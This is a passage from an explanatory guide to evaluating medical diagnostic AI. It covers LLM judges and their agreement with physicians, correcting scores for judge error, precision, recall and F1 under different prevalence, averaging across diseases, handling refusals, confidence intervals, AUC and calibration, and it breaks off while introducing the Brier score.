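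An LLM judge receives the model's diagnosis, the reference diagnosis and a rubric, and returns a verdict or a score, often with a short justification. Because it was trained on a lot of medical text, it can recognize abbreviations and synonyms that nobody listed in advance. It can also apply rules about which differences matter.

The rubric for EDBench-CP asks whether the list names the cause of the patient's chest pain.

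| Score | What the model's list contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The correct cause as the primary diagnosis, with the relevant secondary diagnoses |
| 4 | The correct cause as the primary diagnosis, but with few of the secondary diagnoses or with extra possibilities |
| 3 | The correct cause only as a secondary diagnosis, or a closely related subtype |
| 2 | A wrong primary diagnosis that would lead to similar emergency care |
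| 1 | A wrong primary diagnosis that would lead to different care, or no mention of a dangerous condition in the reference |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The prompt describes every list as an emergency physician's, which hides from the judge whether a person or a model wrote it.

A judge model that is shown the reference diagnosis may score a vague answer too leniently. Fang and colleagues avoid this by giving their judge, GPT-5-mini, the multiple-choice options without saying which is correct. The judge picks the option that names the same condition as the model's answer, or "none", and a program then checks whether that option is correct. This only works if someone has already written plausible wrong options.

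Wu and colleagues compared their judge with simpler measures on 400 diagnosis lists, all from the same model. An emergency physician with 12 years of experience scored each list from 1 to 5 without seeing the judge's scores. The researchers then calculated the correlation (r) between each measure and the physician's scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

They also tested whether the measures could detect dangerous misses among the 139 patients with a time-critical condition, such as a heart attack or pulmonary embolism. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous miss gets a lower score than a randomly chosen case from the rest of this group, so guessing would give 0.5.

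| Measure | Text compared | Correlation with physician | AUC for dangerous misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Full list | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | Full list | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | Primary diagnosis | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Word-level F1 | Primary diagnosis | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Same broad disease category | Primary diagnosis | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| LLM judge | Full list | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The judge was clearly better than the word-overlap measures, which improved when applied only to the primary diagnosis but remained much worse than the judge. However, the evidence comes from one physician's opinion of one model's answers, and the researchers had used the physician's scores on these same lists to improve the judge's rubric. Those improvements probably don't explain the judge's lead, because an earlier judge without them had a correlation of 0.77.

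### Fitting the judge to one physician

The earlier judge was too strict. On average, it scored the lists 0.32 points lower than the physician did, and it gave a 4 to 99 of the 155 lists that the physician had given a 5. Wu and colleagues revised the rubric so that the judge's scores would be distributed more like the physician's. The average difference shrank to -0.03 points.

| | Physician | Judge before revision | Judge after revision |
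|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from physician | | -0.32 | -0.03 |
| Exactly the same score | | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| Within one point | | 86.5% | 79.8% |
| Correlation with physician | | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Lists counted as correct | 58.5% | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| Share of time-critical cases dangerously missed | 29.5% | 28.1% | 27.3% |

The revised judge gave exactly the right score more often, but it also made more large mistakes. An average difference near zero can hide these mistakes, because scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low. Of the 55 lists the physician scored 3, the judge gave only 9 the same score, with 29 scored lower and 17 higher.

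One grader marked 46.0% of the 400 lists correct, while another marked 58.5% of the same lists correct. This 12.5-point gap is larger than many of the differences researchers report between models. The dangerous-miss rate differed by only 2.2 points between the two graders, perhaps because it is easier to recognize a clearly wrong answer than to tell a 3 from a 4.

The revision's benefit is hard to measure because the researchers changed both the rubric and the judge model. They also tested the new judge on the lists they had used for the revision, so it could be less accurate on new ones. The rubric also reflects one physician's style of marking. If that physician marks unusually generously, the judge will too, and a small average difference between their marks doesn't rule this out.

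### How judges compare with physicians and with each other

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger collection of physicians' scores, called GRAND-ROUNDS. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The researchers also had eight language models score the same answers with the same rubrics.

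On the NEJM conference cases, the rubric runs from 0 to 5, and an answer gets a 5 if its list of possible diagnoses includes the correct one. The physicians who graded the answers gave an average of 88% of the maximum score. As judges, GPT-5 gave an average of 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77%, and Claude Opus 4.6 71%. All three were stricter than the physicians, and the choice of judge among them could change a model's score by 9 percentage points.

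On another set of cases, the judges' average scores differed by as much as 17 percentage points, with Gemini giving 74% and Claude 57%. The 19-point rubric used for those cases also gives credit for evidence and next steps, so the larger gap does not come only from disagreement about whether two diagnoses match.

A researcher can't correct for a strict judge by adding a fixed number of points. Claude was the strictest of the three judges on the NEJM cases, but on real emergency cases from a Boston hospital it was more lenient than the physicians, averaging 82% to their 78%.

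Buckley and colleagues also measured how often a judge's score was within one point of the physicians'. GPT-5's scores were that close on 87% of the NEJM answers, compared with 92% for physicians scoring each other's cases. On the emergency cases, Claude reached 91%, slightly above the physicians' 88%. This measure is lenient, because a judge that gives a 4 every time a physician gives a 5 would count as agreeing every time. That helps explain why GPT-5's agreement was so high even though its average score was 8 points too low.

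A common worry is that a language model will favor its own answers when judging diagnoses. The researchers looked for this on four of their five tasks and found no systematic self-preference. Fang and colleagues found none either. Physicians agreed with GPT-5-mini's verdicts on its own answers 78.9% of the time and on other models' answers 81.0% of the time, although the first figure comes from only 19 ratings.

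Training a judge model on physicians' scores can make it agree with physicians more often. Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a freely available model, on scored answers to 2 to 46 cases per task. The resulting model, PrecepTron, agreed with physicians on 92% of the NEJM answers, as often as physicians agreed with each other. Before training, the model agreed with them on 82%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead of training the model improved agreement on some tasks and reduced it on others.

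PrecepTron is also small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so patient records can stay in the hospital. But on the emergency cases, training lowered agreement corrected for chance from 0.68 to 0.60, even though the raw percentage agreement rose. Like the judge for EDBench-CP, PrecepTron also learns the preferences of the physicians who supplied the scores, including any that are hard to justify.

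Using two judges is another way to reduce the influence of any one model. In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade every answer and averaged the results. The researchers' own system, a commercial product, scored 61.9% with one judge and 58.4% with the other. Across all the models tested, the two judges agreed on 86% to 87% of answers, and most of their disagreements canceled out in the total. Averaging can't remove mistakes that both judges make, such as accepting the same vague answer.

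The choice of judge may also affect which model ranks highest. Gemini 2.5 ranked highest when Sarvari and Al-fagih used GPT-4.1 as the judge, while GPT-4.1 ranked highest in a separate set of experiments with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The two sets also differed in other ways, so the judge may not fully explain the change in ranking.

The judge's medical knowledge also affects scores. In the same study, giving GPT-4o a document with the normal ranges for laboratory tests raised its score by an average of 0.8 points, but the researchers saw no significant improvement until they gave the judge the document too.

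### Checking the matches that a judge accepts

Overall agreement doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Fang and colleagues examined the two errors separately by selecting, for each of their seven models, five answers that the judge had accepted and five that it had rejected. Two resident physicians reviewed all 70 answers without knowing the judge's verdict or the reference diagnosis.

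The judge rarely rejected a correct answer. In 68 ratings of rejected answers, the physicians found one match the judge had missed. But in 67 ratings of accepted answers, they agreed with the judge only 46 times (68.7%). Most of the disagreements involved related diagnoses, such as a condition that often occurs alongside the reference diagnosis or a more specific form of it.

The judge added 25.9 points to GPT-5-mini's score by accepting answers that string matching couldn't resolve. If 31.3% of those additions were wrong, the score would fall by about 8 points, from about 76% to 68%. The physicians weren't a perfect standard either, since they agreed with each other on only 84.6% of the answers.

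The judge was fairly consistent, though that doesn't show its labels were correct. When the researchers rescored 6,102 unchanged conversations, about 3% of the labels changed, and no model's accuracy moved by more than 0.8 points in any condition they checked.

The 31.3% is not the judge's false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For example, a judge that accepts 95 of 100 right answers and 100 of 1,000 wrong ones has a false-accept rate of only 10%, but more than half of the answers it accepts are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with.

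### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

To work out how a yes-or-no judge changes a score, you need only its true-accept rate (the share of right answers it accepts) and its false-accept rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). If these are 95% and 10%, for example, the judge rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones.

If the judge accepts 95% of correct diagnoses and 10% of wrong ones, a model that is right in 60 of 100 cases will have an observed score of 61%. The judge accepts 57 of the 60 correct answers and 4 of the 40 wrong ones.

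| True accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 7% | 35.5% |
| 60% | 57% | 4% | 61% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 1% | 86.5% |

The weak model gains 5.5 points because it gives many wrong answers and the judge accepts some of them by mistake. The strong model loses 3.5 points because most of its answers are right and the judge wrongly rejects some of them. The models' ranking stays the same, but the gap between the weakest and strongest shrinks from its true value of 60 points to 51.

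The calculation also works backward:

True accuracy = (observed score − false-accept rate) ÷ (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

For an observed score of 35.5%, this gives (0.355 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.255 ÷ 0.85 = 0.30, which is the correct 30%.

To estimate the two rates in the formula, a researcher needs physicians to grade a sample of answers. The sample has to be fairly large. For example, if the judge accepted 10 out of 100 wrong answers, the real false-accept rate could plausibly be from about 5.5% to 17.4%. An observed score of 35.5% would then correspond to a true accuracy between roughly 23% and 34%, even if the researcher knew the true-accept rate exactly.

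The formula also assumes that both rates are the same for every model, which is doubtful. Some models give vague answers that are easy to accept by mistake. A better model's wrong answers may also be closer to the truth, and the judge in ROUNDS wrongly accepted closely related diagnoses most often. Physicians in that study confirmed 9 of 10 ratings of accepted answers for one model and 6 of 10 for two others, but these samples are too small to show a real difference.

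The ranking of two models can reverse if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of its wrong answers. The second is right 57% of the time, but its wrong answers are vaguer and the judge accepts 20% of them. If the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both, the first model scores 61% and the second 62.8%. If the researcher corrects both scores using a false-accept rate of 10%, the second model still leads, 62.1% to 60%. Physicians would have to grade a separate sample of each model's answers to find the error.

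## Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

After a program has checked which diagnoses match, it can calculate a score from the counts of right and wrong answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with chest pain, the model found 40 of the 50 pulmonary embolisms (true positives, or TP), missed 10 (false negatives, FN), wrongly flagged 50 patients (false positives, FP) and correctly left 900 patients unflagged (true negatives, TN). The five most common measures combine these counts in different ways.

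| Measure | What it measures | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all patients classified correctly | (TP + TN) ÷ all patients | 940/1,000 = 94.0% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of patients with a clot whom the model flags | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 40/50 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without a clot whom the model leaves unflagged | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 900/950 = 94.7% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of flagged patients who have a clot | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 40/90 = 44.4% |
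| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | 80/140 = 0.57 |

Recall and precision both start from the number of patients with a clot whom the model flagged. Recall divides this by the number of patients who have a clot, but nobody knows who they are when the model gives its answer. Precision divides it by the number of patients the model flagged, so it is more useful to a doctor looking at a flag. In this example, slightly more than half of the flagged patients don't have a clot.

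F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. If 50 of 1,000 patients had a disease and a model flagged all 1,000, its recall would be 100% and its precision 5%. The ordinary average of those is 52.5%, but the F1 is only 9.5%.

### Accuracy when a disease is rare

A model that never flags anyone would be right about the 950 patients without a clot and wrong about the other 50. Its accuracy would be 95.0%, higher than the 94.0% of the model that found 40 clots, but its recall and F1 would both be 0.

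An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a useless model would score. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) recommends reporting the score of a program that flags patients at random, at the same rate as the disease occurs. Here, such a program would flag 5% of patients and be right 90.5% of the time. Another option is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. The model that found 40 clots gets 87.4%, and the one that never flags anyone gets 50%.

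This problem mainly affects yes-or-no questions and short lists of diseases. In a test like the NEJM conference cases, nearly every patient has a different disease, so giving the same answer every time would not produce a high score.

### How prevalence changes precision

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose a hospital uses the same model on a wider group of patients, only 0.5% of whom have a clot, and that recall and specificity don't change. Of 10,000 patients, 50 have a clot, and the model flags 40 of them. It also wrongly flags about 524 (5.3%) of the 9,950 patients without a clot. Precision falls to 40/564, or about 7%.

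The general formula is:

Precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

| Prevalence | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94.7% | 93.8% | 0.86 | 87.4% |
| 5% | 80% | 94.7% | 44.4% | 0.57 | 94.0% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 94.7% | 7.1% | 0.13 | 94.7% |

The model recognizes clots equally well in all three rows. F1 falls along with precision, while accuracy rises slightly because most of the added patients are easy to classify.

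Researchers often use a higher proportion of sick patients in a test than a clinic would see, because a test with natural proportions would need thousands of cases to include enough patients with a rare disease. This is a reasonable way to measure recall, but the precision and F1 from such a test don't apply to the clinic. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 2,400 patients with abdominal pain, all of whom had appendicitis, cholecystitis, pancreatitis or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon). Emergency departments also see many people with abdominal pain who have none of these conditions, and the test doesn't measure how often a model would wrongly diagnose them with appendicitis.

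Precision can fall sharply when a disease is rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. They applied it to 894 women about to have surgery, 49% of whom had a malignant tumor. At a probability cutoff of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, 414 of whom had a malignant tumor, for a precision of 71.6%. In a clinic where only 5% of tumors were malignant, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 12%.

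Even that figure is approximate, because recall and specificity can also change from place to place. Patients at a general clinic may have earlier, milder disease that is harder to detect. Testing the model on the same mix of patients that the clinic sees avoids guessing at these changes.

### What F1 leaves out

F1 doesn't use true negatives. If the chest-pain test had included another 9,000 patients without a clot and the model had flagged none of them, F1 would still be 0.57, even though the share of clot-free patients wrongly flagged would have fallen from 5.3% to 0.5%.

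The score also depends on which group the researcher calls positive. If the task is to identify patients without a clot, the same 1,000 answers give an F1 of 0.97.

F1 also does not account for any difference in harm between a missed disease and a false alarm. Suppose Model A is the model from the example, and Model B misses twice as many clots but raises half as many false alarms.

| | Model A | Model B |
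|---|---|---|
| Clots found | 40 | 30 |
| Clots missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 50 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| F2 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The two models have the same F1, and Model B has the higher accuracy. But most doctors would probably prefer Model A, since a false alarm usually leads to a scan while a missed clot can kill. If missing a clot is nine times as bad as a false alarm, Model B's 10 extra misses do as much harm as 90 false alarms, and Model B avoids only 25 false alarms.

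F2, in the last row, is one of the F-beta measures, for which the researcher must choose how much weight to give recall. The formula for F2 is 5TP ÷ (5TP + 4FN + FP), so a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm in the denominator. Like F1, F2 ignores true negatives.

### Guidance on choosing a measure

Van Calster and colleagues advise against using accuracy or F1 to evaluate models that estimate the probability of a disease. They checked 32 measures for two properties. A measure should be "proper", which means that no probabilities are expected to score better than the correct ones. It should also either describe only statistical performance or correctly account for the harm done by each kind of error. F1 was the only measure with neither property. Accuracy isn't proper either, unless the cutoff for flagging a patient is 50%.

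An improper measure can get worse when a model's probabilities become more accurate, as happened with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that a tumor is malignant. The women had 23% more malignant tumors than ADNEX predicted. When researchers corrected its probabilities, it missed fewer cancers at the 10% cutoff but flagged more benign tumors, and both accuracy and F1 got worse. A 10% cutoff means that doctors are willing to do up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer they treat, but accuracy counts every unnecessary operation as heavily as a missed cancer.

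The published version of this guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), instead recommends AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives. Van Calster and colleagues accept recall and specificity, or precision and negative predictive value, as additional description.

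*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical image analysis from 73 experts, allows accuracy or balanced accuracy for sorting images into categories, depending on how common each category is. It recommends a measure called expected cost when some errors are worse than others. It also recommends using several measures together, because any one of them can hide a weakness.

The case for keeping F1 is strongest when a model writes a list of diagnoses in its own words. Lists like "pneumonia, atrial fibrillation" usually come without probabilities, so a researcher can't calculate AUC or draw a calibration plot. They also have no meaningful true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues make no claims about medical tasks of this kind, such as finding lesions in a scan, and *Metrics reloaded* recommends F-beta for them. Scoring a list of diagnoses is similar to scoring a list of lesions,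 because in both cases the program matches the model's proposed items to those in a reference.

For a yes-or-no question about one disease, F1 adds little to precision and recall because readers can calculate it from them. If a paper reports only F1, readers can't work out the other two.

Accuracy is also reasonable when each case has one correct diagnosis and the model gives one answer. It is then the share of cases the model got right.

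### Averaging over many diseases

When a test covers several diseases, a researcher can calculate precision, recall and F1 for each one by treating it as a yes-or-no question. There are three common ways to combine the results. A micro-average adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives for all the diseases and calculates one score from the totals. A macro-average is the plain average of the diseases' separate scores. A weighted average weights each of those scores by the number of patients with the disease.

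Suppose a test has 80 patients with pneumonia, 10 with a pulmonary embolism and 10 with an aortic dissection. Model C defaults to pneumonia in unclear cases. It correctly diagnoses all 80 pneumonia cases, but only 4 of the embolisms and 2 of the dissections. Model D correctly diagnoses 9 of the embolisms and 9 of the dissections, but it misdiagnoses 16 of the pneumonia cases, 8 as embolisms and 8 as dissections.

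| F1 | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Aortic dissection | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **Micro-average** | **0.86** | **0.82** |
| **Macro-average** | **0.61** | **0.74** |
| **Weighted average** | **0.826** | **0.835** |

Model C has the higher micro-average because pneumonia makes up most of the test. Model D scores much higher on the macro-average, which gives the 10 dissections as much weight as the 80 pneumonias. The weighted averages are almost equal. Since every patient here has one disease and every answer names one, the micro-average equals accuracy.

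A micro-average estimates how often the model would be right if patients had the same mix of diseases as the test set. A macro-average better shows whether the model can recognize rare diseases, but it is less stable. If only 10 patients in the test set have a disease, one extra miss lowers its recall by 10 percentage points.

An average score can hide a disease that the model can't diagnose. In Hager and colleagues' study, the medical model Meditron matched or beat the other language models on appendicitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis. But it failed on cholecystitis, because it diagnosed most of those patients with "gallstones" and didn't mention the inflammation. *Metrics reloaded* recommends reporting scores for each category as well as the average.

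### Patients with several diagnoses

Many hospital patients have more than one diagnosis, so the researcher has to compare the model's list with the reference list. In EarlyDx, the judge pairs matching diagnoses from the two lists. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of diagnoses the model gave, and recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of diagnoses in the reference. If a patient has two recorded diagnoses and the model lists five, including both of them, its precision is 2/5, its recall is 2/2 and its F1 is 0.57.

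The main results are micro-averages for the directly supported diagnoses. The trained model is the small one described earlier. "With examples" means the prompt included five sample cases with short answers.

| | Diagnoses per visit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.43 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 with examples | 2.21 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
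| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.78 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with examples | 2.76 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Clinician (1,000 visits) | 2.58 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

Much of the difference in F1 comes from the length of the lists. The full reference averages 1.43 diagnoses per visit, so a model that lists 5.78 can't have a precision above about 0.25 or an F1 above about 0.40, even if it finds every one. Giving Claude five examples raised its F1 from 0.28 to 0.40 because its lists became shorter, although it found fewer of the recorded diagnoses.

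Li and colleagues therefore also compared recall after cutting every list to the same length. With up to five diagnoses per list, Claude found 81% of the supported diagnoses, GPT-5.5 77% and the trained model 54%. With only one diagnosis per list, the trained model still found 51%. A hospital that wants one working diagnosis on a screen might prefer the trained model, while a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to check might prefer Claude.

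F1 also treats all diagnoses as equally important. On six time-critical conditions, including heart attack, sepsis and stroke, the clinician found 78% of the recorded cases with a precision of 44%. Claude found 85% with a precision of no more than 28%. The trained model had the best overall F1 and the highest precision on these conditions (78%), but it found only 54% of the cases. That would be a worrying miss rate, although many of the cases weren't yet confirmed at admission. The trained model found 85% of the cases that the evidence directly supported, more than any other model. The comparison is rough because the clinician and two of the models were scored on smaller samples.

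All these figures depend on the judge's matching. A second language model rescored all 6,975 test visits and found the same number of pairs as the judge in 89.7% of them. A manual review of 100 visits agreed with the judge on 94. The two judges were within one pair of each other in 99.9% of visits, but this is weak evidence of agreement. Most visits have only one or two recorded diagnoses, so a difference of one pair can mean that one judge counted a patient's only diagnosis as found and the other counted it as missed.

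Sarvari and Al-fagih reported only recall for their 1,000 hospital admissions. They argue that a billing record doesn't list everything a patient has, so a diagnosis missing from it isn't necessarily a false positive. They also rejected specificity because, with 13,000 possible diagnoses, nearly any model would score close to 100%. A model could list five wrong diagnoses and still score above 99.9%. Both points are sound, but when recall is the only metric, a model can score higher just by listing more diseases.

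### Refusals and unreadable answers

A language model sometimes refuses to give a diagnosis, or gives one in a form that the scoring program can't read. The researcher has to decide how to handle these cases. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 300 cases and gets 240 of the remaining 270 right. Its accuracy is 80.0% if the researcher counts refusals as wrong and 88.9% if the researcher excludes them.

Excluding refusals from the score favors a model that refuses the hardest cases. Fang and colleagues count refusals as wrong, along with answers that neither the program nor the judge could resolve. Sarvari and Al-fagih instead reran failed requests until failures affected fewer than 0.25% of the recorded diagnoses. Rerunning keeps most failures out of the score, but a doctor using the model would still have to handle them.

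Refusals can inflate accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If a scoring program searches each response for the word "yes" and treats everything else as "no", it counts a refusal as correct for every patient without the disease. On the chest-pain test, a model that refused every request would score 95.0%.

In Hager and colleagues' study, Llama 2 Chat broke the formatting instructions for its diagnosis on almost every patient when given all the patient's information at once, while WizardLM rarely did. Many of the errors were easy to catch, but a scoring program that didn't allow for them would have measured how well the models followed instructions more than how well they diagnosed. Reporting the number of refusals and unreadable answers separately lets readers see how much they affect the score.

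### Changes in wording and answer format

The 10.6-point drop in accuracy on cholecystitis mentioned earlier came from Hager and colleagues' tests of WizardLM, when they asked for the "main diagnosis". Zhou and colleagues' review wrongly attributes it to the phrase "primary diagnosis", which lowered accuracy by only 5.2 points. "Primary diagnosis" also raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by 8.7 points, and reordering the test results changed it by up to 18.0 points.

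These models are now several generations old. An agent described in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* has since reached 88.4% accuracy on cases from the same hospital database. But in Sarvari and Al-fagih's 2025 comparison, which included much newer models, the share of diagnoses found still varied significantly among three prompts. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, generally made little difference. If a researcher tries many prompts and reports only the best result, the score will probably overstate how well the model does with other prompts.

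The answer format can have a larger effect than the prompt. In Fang and colleagues' study, models averaged 76.9% with multiple-choice options and 57.0% without them. Guessing explains part of the gap, since a model that answers 57% of the questions correctly without options and guesses the rest from four options would score about 68%. The options can also help by naming a disease the model wouldn't have generated, or by letting it rule out the alternatives.

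The gap also varied widely. Removing the options lowered the average from 79.7% to 44.3% on a set of public dermatology cases, and from 85.7% to 71.6% on questions from medical entrance exams. On 600 cases from another medical exam, it changed which model was better. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B beat Google's MedGemma-27B by 85.8% to 75.3% with options, but lost by 58.3% to 64.2% without them. A multiple-choice score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do when a doctor asks what is wrong with a patient and gives no options.

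### How much a score could vary by chance

A test uses a sample of patients, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how large that difference could be. If a model is right in 240 of 300 cases, its accuracy is 80%, and the usual approximation gives:

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 300) = 0.80 ± 0.045

The interval runs from about 75.5% to 84.5%. Halving its width would take four times as many cases, or 1,200.

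Recall is less certain because it depends only on the patients who have the disease. If 15 of the 300 patients have a pulmonary embolism and the model finds 12, its recall is also 80%. But the interval, calculated with a method better suited to small samples, runs from about 55% to 93%, so the model might miss almost half of all clots or fewer than one in ten.

Asking a model the same questions again doesn't solve this problem. Hager and colleagues ran each model 20 times on 80 patients, which shows how much its answers vary between runs, but the 1,600 answers per model still come from only 80 patients. The interval also doesn't cover errors caused by wrong reference diagnoses or a judge's mistakes, and these errors don't shrink as the test gets larger.

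When two models take the same test, the cases that only one of them gets right are more informative than their separate confidence intervals. Suppose one model scores 80% on 300 cases and another scores 76%, a difference of 12 cases. If only the first model is right in 16 cases and only the second is right in 4, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 1 time in 85. If the numbers are 36 and 24, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 1 time in 6, so the test gives little reason to think either model is better.

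## AUC and the probabilities behind it

AUC measures how well a model's scores, such as a 0.7 probability of pulmonary embolism, separate patients with the disease from patients without it. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 instead use only whether each patient was flagged. A statistical model like ADNEX always produces a score, but a language model may just write "this is most likely a pulmonary embolism". Researchers then have to extract a score, and the same model can have a very different AUC depending on how they do this.

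### Building the ROC curve

Suppose a model scores five patients. The two with the disease get 0.9 and 0.6, and the three without it get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. To turn the scores into decisions, a researcher chooses a threshold and flags every patient who scores at or above it. The table shows the results as the threshold drops to each patient's score in turn. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease who are flagged, or 1 minus specificity.

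| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0/2 | 0/3 | None flagged |
| 0.9 | 1/2 | 0/3 | 1/1 |
| 0.7 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 2/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.1 | 2/2 | 3/3 | 2/5 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. Each time the falling threshold passes a patient, the curve moves up if the patient has the disease and right if not. AUC, also written AUROC, is the area under this curve. Here the curve has a height of 1/2 for the first third of its width and 1 for the rest, so the area is (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 1) = 5/6, or 0.83.

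Comparing each patient who has the disease with each patient who doesn't gives the same AUC. Two patients with the disease and three without make six pairs, and the patient with the disease has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6. In the remaining pair, the patient with the disease has a score of 0.6 and the other patient has 0.7. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

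A tied pair counts as half. If the model had given 0.9 to everyone except the last patient, four of the six pairs would be tied and the AUC would be (2 + 4 × 1/2) ÷ 6 = 0.67. If it had given all five patients the same score, the AUC would be 0.5.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If you divide every score by ten, the patients with the disease get 0.09 and 0.06 and the others get 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. Five of the six pairs are still in order, so the AUC stays at 0.83. But the model now gives these patients an average risk of about 5%, although two of the five have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model. If its probabilities were divided by 100, its AUC would still be 0.91, but doctors who followed them would advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery.

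### Four ways to get a score from a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can ask "Does the patient have sepsis? A. Yes, B. No" and use the probability of "A" as the patient's score. This score measures how likely the model is to continue the text with that letter, which may have little to do with how often such patients have sepsis.

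Token probabilities are harder to use with free text because a diagnosis has many names. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "pulmonary embolism" and 0.3 to "PE", a program that looks only for the full name will record 0.5 instead of at least 0.8. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, and writes that the patient has a clot, it may then give "yes" a probability close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was. Some companies also don't provide token probabilities, which is why Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had to leave out Claude and Gemini in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*.

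Asking the model for its confidence works with any chatbot and gives a number that a doctor can read. But the model generates this number the same way as the rest of its text, and the numbers tend to be high and round. When Bentegeac and colleagues asked nine models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the ratings were mostly above 80 and in multiples of 5, which creates many ties. The researcher must also check what the confidence refers to. If a model answers "no embolism" with 90% confidence, that implies a 10% chance of embolism, so a program that records 0.9 will rank the patient among those most likely to have one.

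A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers name pulmonary embolism, the score is 0.7. This measures how stable the answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1. Twenty answers allow only 21 scores, so ties are common here too. Free-text answers also need matching before counting, because the same diagnosis can be worded in different ways.

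The fourth method uses the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a patient's record. A researcher uses these numbers from patients with known diagnoses to train a classifier, a separate and much simpler program that predicts the diagnosis. The classifier's score reflects how often similar patients in the training data had the disease. This method requires access to the model's internals and records from labeled patients. The classifier can also learn a hospital's recording errors. Its AUC measures the language model and classifier together, and the diagnoses the language model writes may be much better or worse.

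### Calibration and the Brier score

A calibration plot shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low. The researcher sorts patients by predicted probability into groups, often ten of equal size. Each group becomes a point, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who had the disease on the vertical axis. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show that the predictions were too high.

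Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number, the average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 patients a probability of 0.9 and 45 of them (75%) have the disease. The gap for this group is 0.15. The model gives another 40 patients a probability of 0.2 and 8 of them (20%) have the disease, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

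Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the researcher groups the predictions, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group. It also doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat the calibration plot, with confidence intervals, as the main tool for checking calibration.

The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average squared difference between each patient's probability and the outcome, which is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the others. For the original five patients:

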